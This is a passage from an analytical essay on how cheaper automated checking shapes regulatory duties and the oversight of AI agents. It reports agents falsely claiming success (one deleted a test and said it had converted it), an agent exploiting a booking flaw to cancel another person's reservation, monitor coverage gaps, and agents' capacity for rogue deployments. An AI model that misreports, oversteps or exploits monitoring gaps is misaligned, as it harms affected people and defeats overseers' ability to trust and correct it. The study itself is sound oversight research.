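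They also suggest rewarding firms that use approved compliance software. Inspectors might visit these firms less often, or courts might presume that the firms had followed the rules. Firms could choose whether to use the software, but those that declined would face more inspections and have a weaker defence, so most would probably feel obliged to buy it. Some of the new checking would then merely replace visits from inspectors.

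### What officials already expect

US prosecutors consider the quality of a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it. Under the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, as revised in September 2024, they ask whether compliance staff have suitable data and tools, and whether the company puts much more technology into finding business opportunities than into detecting risks. A company breaks no law by having poor answers, but one that uses AI to price every sale and a spreadsheet to look for bribes would have trouble explaining the difference to prosecutors. Cheap software can therefore create pressure to monitor even if the company bought it for something else, because using AI elsewhere raises expectations for compliance.

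Ofcom, which regulates online safety in the UK, has come closer to an automatability trigger. In June 2025 it proposed that certain platforms use software to find several kinds of illegal material, including fraud and previously unknown images of child abuse. Each platform would first assess whether an accurate, effective and unbiased tool existed, and whether it was technically possible to use that tool on its service. If both were true, Ofcom would expect the platform to use the tool. Ofcom would leave the assessment to the platform, whereas O'Keefe and Frazier would give it to a government minister. A platform could therefore try to avoid the duty by setting a very high standard for accuracy.

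Both texts link what an institution should check to what technology can do. Neither shows that a low price alone creates an expectation to check, since a cheap but inaccurate tool would not meet Ofcom's conditions. The EU's Digital Services Act also bars governments from imposing a general obligation on platforms to monitor everything their users post, however cheap monitoring becomes.

### Duties that lawmakers postponed

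The EU's delay of duties under its AI Act suggests that cheaper compliance does not reliably lead to more duties. The Act should have been an early example of that effect. Ohm chose it partly because the companies it covers are so well placed to automate their own paperwork. Most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

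AI had become much better at paperwork since the EU passed the AI Act in 2024, but companies still complained about the burden and lawmakers still gave them more time. One reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. A language model can draft a company's documentation overnight, but it can't determine which tests will satisfy an unfinished standard. Ohm made an exception for ambiguous rules, but the postponement still counts against his claim that compliance costs no longer belong in the debate.

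The European Commission originally proposed something like a trigger. The duties would have started a fixed time after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the two dates above. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for a date much more easily than for an official's future decision, which is also a practical objection to O'Keefe and Frazier's idea.

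American regulators have also relaxed some duties while AI has become cheaper. For example, they confirmed that banks don't have to document a decision not to report a payment. These cases show that other pressures can easily outweigh cost, but cost may still matter, because both governments might have relaxed the rules further if compliance had been more expensive.

### Once the software has seen something

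A law can require an institution to act on what it knows without requiring it to look. Under US law, for example, an online company that knows of child sexual abuse images on its service must report them, but it has no duty to search for them.

Holding companies responsible for what they find could give them a reason not to check. In the early 1990s a US court held that CompuServe, which did not review what appeared on its service, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter there. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as the publisher of its users' messages, partly because it moderated them. Congress passed a law the following year to protect platforms that moderate. The duty to report abuse images has not stopped many large companies from searching for them voluntarily.

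In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about violence. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that OpenAI had sent the account to human reviewers and banned it, but had not told the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026, according to the authorities, the account's owner killed her mother and half-brother, and then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. She had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting.

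If OpenAI had not monitored conversations automatically, it would probably never have noticed the first account, and nobody could have blamed it for failing to report what it saw. Families of seven victims sued in April, and 30 people who had been at the school filed further complaints in September. The September plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators considered the account a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations and policy team overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies that political or public relations concerns played any part.

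The lawsuits raise the question of whether a company has a legal duty to warn the police about a user. People in the United States generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's violence, but in 1976 California's supreme court recognised an exception for therapists who learn that a patient is dangerous. A chatbot company has far more users than any therapist has patients, and it knows most of them much less well, so it isn't obvious that the exception should extend to chatbot companies.

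OpenAI has loosened its own criteria for contacting the police in the meantime. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that the company would report the 2025 account if it found it today. The shooting can't explain all of this, because she wrote in late February that outside experts had begun helping to refine the criteria several months earlier. But political pressure probably explains some of the other promises in her letter, such as a direct contact for the Canadian police. Ministers had warned that same week that they would legislate if OpenAI did not act quickly, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026).

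On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or slightly over two a day, from a service with hundreds of millions of users. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that it gave no baseline. We therefore can't tell whether referrals have risen since the shooting, or how many concerned a real danger. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which may help if it includes earlier figures.

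Hand's formula would probably favour many more reports than this. Suppose an attack would do $100 million of harm, a report costs $1,000 in staff and police time, and the police prevent every attack that someone reports. The formula then favours reporting any user with more than a one in 100,000 chance of carrying one out. If a police visit does $10,000 of harm to an innocent person, the threshold rises to about one in 9,000. Police acting on reports at that threshold would visit about 9,000 people for every attack they prevented.

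Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, argues that the law should require AI companies to report violent threats, because they now regulate themselves. If such a law punished companies for missing a threat but not for reporting a harmless user, they would have the same incentive to over-report as the banks in Takáts's model, and software could write the reports for almost nothing. Lawmakers could require a trained person to review each case first, which would keep out many of the worst reports, but the number of reviewers would then limit how many threats a company could report in time.

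## What this means for supervising AI systems

OpenAI found the first Tumbler Ridge account because its software was monitoring users' conversations. AI companies also use software to monitor their own agents, AI systems that take actions such as running code or sending messages. These agents now produce more work than people have time to read. As AI gets cheaper, a developer can afford more checks but also has far more work to check.

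### Too much to check, or too hard to check

The term "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. One of the paper's examples is a robot that learns to clean an office. Its trainers know what a clean office looks like, and the best way to judge the robot would be to inspect the office for a few hours, but they don't have time to do that after every training run. They have to rely on quicker checks, such as whether they can see any dirt, and a robot could pass that check by pushing the dirt under a rug.

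Later researchers often used the term for a harder problem. A 2022 paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. If a supervisor can't follow a proof written by a model, more time may not help.

Cheaper supervision can help with either problem, but money spent on one can't be spent on the other. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 agent sessions a day and the cost of a check falls by 90%. For the same money, the developer could check 10,000 sessions as lightly as before, or put ten times as much machine effort into each of the 1,000.

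Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. About 2 per cent of them, or roughly 170 sessions, contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. Someone who read 50 sessions would expect to find one such case and could easily find none, so measuring the rate takes a lot of reading. Some cases also require careful reading. In one, an agent failed to convert a test to a new format, deleted it, and reported that it had converted the tests.

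A reviewer who saw only the agent's final report would have approved it. If 2 per cent of sessions end in a false report like this one, skimming 10,000 final reports might find none of the 200 cases, while reading 1,000 sessions in full could find about 20. Adding more AI reviewers deepens the review less than it seems to, because AI judges tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

### When the work grows too

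Supervising AI systems differs from monitoring payments or seat belt use because AI makes both the checks and the work being checked cheaper to produce. Software that reads payments doesn't create more payments, and a camera that spots seat belts doesn't put more cars on the road.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Outputs checked | 20 | 100 |
| Coverage | 20% | 10% |
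| Outputs left unchecked | 80 | 900 |

In this example, coverage halves and there are more than eleven times as many unchecked outputs, even though the developer does five times as much checking, which looks like the expansion that Jevons's argument predicts. Even at an elasticity of one, coverage would fall if the cost of a check fell tenfold and output grew more than tenfold.

Anthropic published a study of its own workforce in October 2026. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports that the company's engineers were saving code changes at five times the rate of six months earlier. If reviewers had read 20 per cent of code changes at the start of that period and kept reading the same number, their coverage would have fallen to 4 per cent.

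By August, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half their working week. If the agents' output doubled again, reading it all would take more than the whole week.

Anthropic's staff responded by building tools to manage the agents. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer*, reports that the share of agent sessions spent on "meta work", which includes building monitors and checking output, rose from 10 to 22 per cent in six months.

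This may be the best sign that supervision can grow faster than the work it covers. However, meta work also includes managing other agents and writing instructions for them, which can increase output without checking any of it. The figures also don't show that cheaper checking caused the growth, since staff with five times as much code to handle would probably have needed more checking tools regardless of what they cost.

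### When the overseer is weaker

If people can't read everything, AI systems have to do much of the reading, and they may be less capable than the systems they check. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such oversight would succeed by modelling it as a game between an overseer and a more capable system, each with an Elo rating like those used in chess. On the standard scale, a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of eleven, counting a draw as half a win.

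The researchers estimated how a system's skill at oversight depends on its general intelligence. In their model, a system below a certain level of general ability has no useful skill at a given oversight task. Above that level, its skill rises steadily until extra ability stops helping. They tried the model on a modified version of the mathematical game Nim, then applied it to four contests: the party game Mafia, a debate, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a war game.

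They also studied "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to check a still stronger one. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that this would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in the search for backdoors and 9.4 per cent in the war game. The rates were lower still for stronger systems.

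More levels mean a smaller gap at each one, but also more places for the chain to fail. Here is an invented example with a total gap of 400 points, in a task that favours the overseer by 400 points at every level:

| Levels | Gap at each level | Chance of success at each level | Chance that every level succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% |
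| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |

Two levels of oversight are best here. If cheaper supervision led a developer to add two more, its oversight would get slightly worse. Cheap monitors also tend to be smaller and weaker models, so using them can widen the gap in capability between the overseer and the system it monitors.

These success rates come from games and a model of them, so they do not estimate how often a real laboratory would catch a dangerous agent. A real agent might also have to misbehave many times to do much harm. If each attempt carried an independent 10 per cent risk of detection, an agent that tried 20 times would have an 88 per cent chance of being caught at least once. That chance would be much lower if one attempt were enough, or if a monitor that missed the first attempt missed the others for the same reason.

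### What the laboratories disclose

According to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, AI monitors are now the main way AI companies oversee the agents they use internally, and these monitors are often built from the developers' own models. The first claim they want outside evaluators to test is that the monitors cover every internal use. They list a monitor's ability to detect misbehaviour as a separate claim, because a developer could run a poor monitor on every use.

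Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's monitor covered roughly 75 to 94 per cent of the company's internal agent traffic. If nobody watched the rest, the unwatched share was between 6 and 25 per cent, a fourfold difference. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They had access to the monitor's prompts and the company's internal code, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. OpenAI was expanding the system at the time, and they did not establish how much the expanded version covers.

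Anthropic's disclosures have become much longer. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for later requirements. They assessed the chance that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own against people's wishes, and called the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use. The appendix separates checks made after an agent has acted from measures that block an action, and also covers reviews of code changes.

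The same report disclosed failures of coverage. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a case of unmonitored agents having unrestricted access to sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also admitted to a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, and this gap affected its rating for chemical and biological risks. A developer can miss a gap in its coverage for most of a year, so outsiders should treat any single coverage figure with some caution.

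The most detailed figures on customer use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which sampled nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Claude judged that about 80 per cent of the actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent looked irreversible. Anthropic could see each action but could not reliably link the actions into sessions, so even checking every action could miss harm that appears only when several are read together. The paper studies how people use agents and gives no figure for the share of customer use that Anthropic monitors for misconduct.

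Much less is public about who reads the alerts. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of one incident. The monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run didn't end for another 2.5 hours. This is a single case that OpenAI chose to publish, and it doesn't show how many alerts a typical reviewer gets or how many go unread.

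Outsiders now see more than they did in 2025. For a month in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they monitored AI use. But any company could withdraw without the public knowing, and the companies decided which confidential details METR could publish. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell which of the four monitored most.

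In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories publish three measures, including how well they oversee their agents' actions. The company then gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presented this access as following from a commitment the company had made the month before, and noted that it had also signed a White House accord on outside evaluation. Cheap software does not explain the change, since oversight by skilled people inside a company is expensive. Political pressure and a series of incidents are more likely causes.

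### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic's August report raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals people did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

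The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the risk is low mainly because models have weak capabilities, it will rise as they improve unless monitoring improves too. As a model becomes more capable, its developer has to rely more on safeguards and alignment training, which were not METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low.

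METR describes the October review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. For an earlier review, of a report on a single model, METR (2026) had received other materials as well as the unredacted text. The October review therefore judges Anthropic's written case, and a team with full access might have found the monitoring better or worse than it appeared from the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

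### Does cheap supervision lead to more delegation?

People sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, which is called risk compensation. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Similarly, a developer that trusts a cheap monitor may give AI agents more work, or more dangerous work, than it would without one.

The more harmful actions a monitor stops, the more tasks a developer can delegate before total harm returns to its old level. If the monitor stops 80 per cent of harmful actions, each task carries a fifth of its former risk, so total harm stays below its old level until the developer delegates five times as many equally risky tasks. If it stops half, total harm returns to its old level once the number of tasks doubles.

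Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93 per cent of these requests and many stopped paying close attention. The company introduced an "auto mode" in which classifiers decide instead, and later made it the default.

*Approval is not oversight* (2026), by Unless, a company that sells AI agents, describes Anthropic's trial with 1,053 paid testers. People caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, compared with 89 per cent for an automated check. Their catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 800 commands that people had approved, while people blocked only six that it would have allowed.

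Out of every 1,000 dangerous commands, human approval would let through 864 and the automated check 110. Risk compensation would therefore cancel the benefit of switching to the automated check only if users issued nearly eight times as many dangerous commands. But this calculation treats all dangerous commands as equally bad, and a smaller increase could cancel the benefit if the extra work involved more valuable systems. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

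Whether auto mode led people to delegate more is unknown. Anthropic's usage data from before its introduction show that delegation was already growing:

| | Earlier or less experienced | Later or more experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which users approved every action automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which users interrupted the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
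| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

Auto mode adds a check for users who already approved every request automatically. It replaces a human check only for users who were still reading the requests. The same product can therefore increase oversight for some customers and reduce it for others.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users still supervise Claude, because they interrupt more often even as they approve more automatically. That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. About 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

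Among customers' own agents, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex tasks. Either could reduce human involvement even if monitoring made no one feel safer. To test for risk compensation, Anthropic could give auto mode to a random half of new users and compare how much work each half hands over and how risky it is. Its published comparison measures only which check catches more commands.

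### Whom the records expose

An agent's log also records what people did. It may contain a customer's medical question, or show that an engineer approved 400 requests in an afternoon, spending two seconds on each. A manager who kept the log to investigate the agent could use it in the engineer's next performance review.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem, building on Philip Agre's 1990s theory of "capture", in which an organisation rearranges an activity so that computers can track it. A company that wants to oversee an AI system has to decide what to record, get staff to work in a way that produces those records, and store and analyse them. People may change their behaviour to suit the records, or try to avoid being recorded.

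A survey of 100 practitioners found that keeping records for accountability was widespread, and that some employees resisted the practices it imposed on them. The survey can't show how often such records harm anyone. Police unions resisted body cameras, and the survey suggests that employees can also resist monitoring when its official target is an algorithm.

The records can protect people too. In one of the paper's examples, an employer uses an algorithm to monitor office attendance and performance. If the employer has to document how the algorithm works, staff may be able to find out what it measures and challenge those measures. But a log detailed enough to explain an unfair decision may also be detailed enough to monitor the person who complained about it.

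Protecting users' privacy makes AI monitoring harder to check. Because of its privacy rules, Anthropic could not manually inspect the data behind Claude's judgements of customers' agents, which made it harder to find out whether those judgements were right. It validated them on internal data where it could.

### Can supervision keep up?

The auto mode trial offers some support for optimism, because a cheap automated check did much better than tired people and did not get worse as it handled more requests. Rein notes that current models seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of traces in logs and in the models' written reasoning.

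*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) describes how supervision could keep pace with the work of AI agents. The cost of checking each change has to fall as the number of changes rises, and checks have to extend to everything agents take on. Records have to stay up to date, and the process has to improve with experience. People have the final say only on changes to important decisions or to agreements between parts of a system, which is close to what Hill calls authorisation. If 1,000 changes contain 20 such decisions, and 10,000 changes contain 40, the amount of checking can grow tenfold while the work for people only doubles. People would then not need to review every change, and a fall in the share they review would not be a sign of failure.

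A sceptic would reply that somebody has to pick out those 40 decisions. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Fortin compared managing agents to looking after small children, who make as much noise about an unopened drink as about a bleeding finger. A request may also show no sign of danger. In an Australian case described in Unless, a user asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking system, cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the waiting list, and moved its user up. Approving the booking would have looked routine, so a rule that sent only important decisions to a person would probably have let it through.

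The sceptic can also point out that monitoring has looked adequate partly because models have been too weak to exploit its gaps. METR judged that agents in early 2026 could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. Cheaper monitors will help only if they also get better at recognising what stronger agents do. The laboratories have published much less about this ability than about how quickly their agents work.
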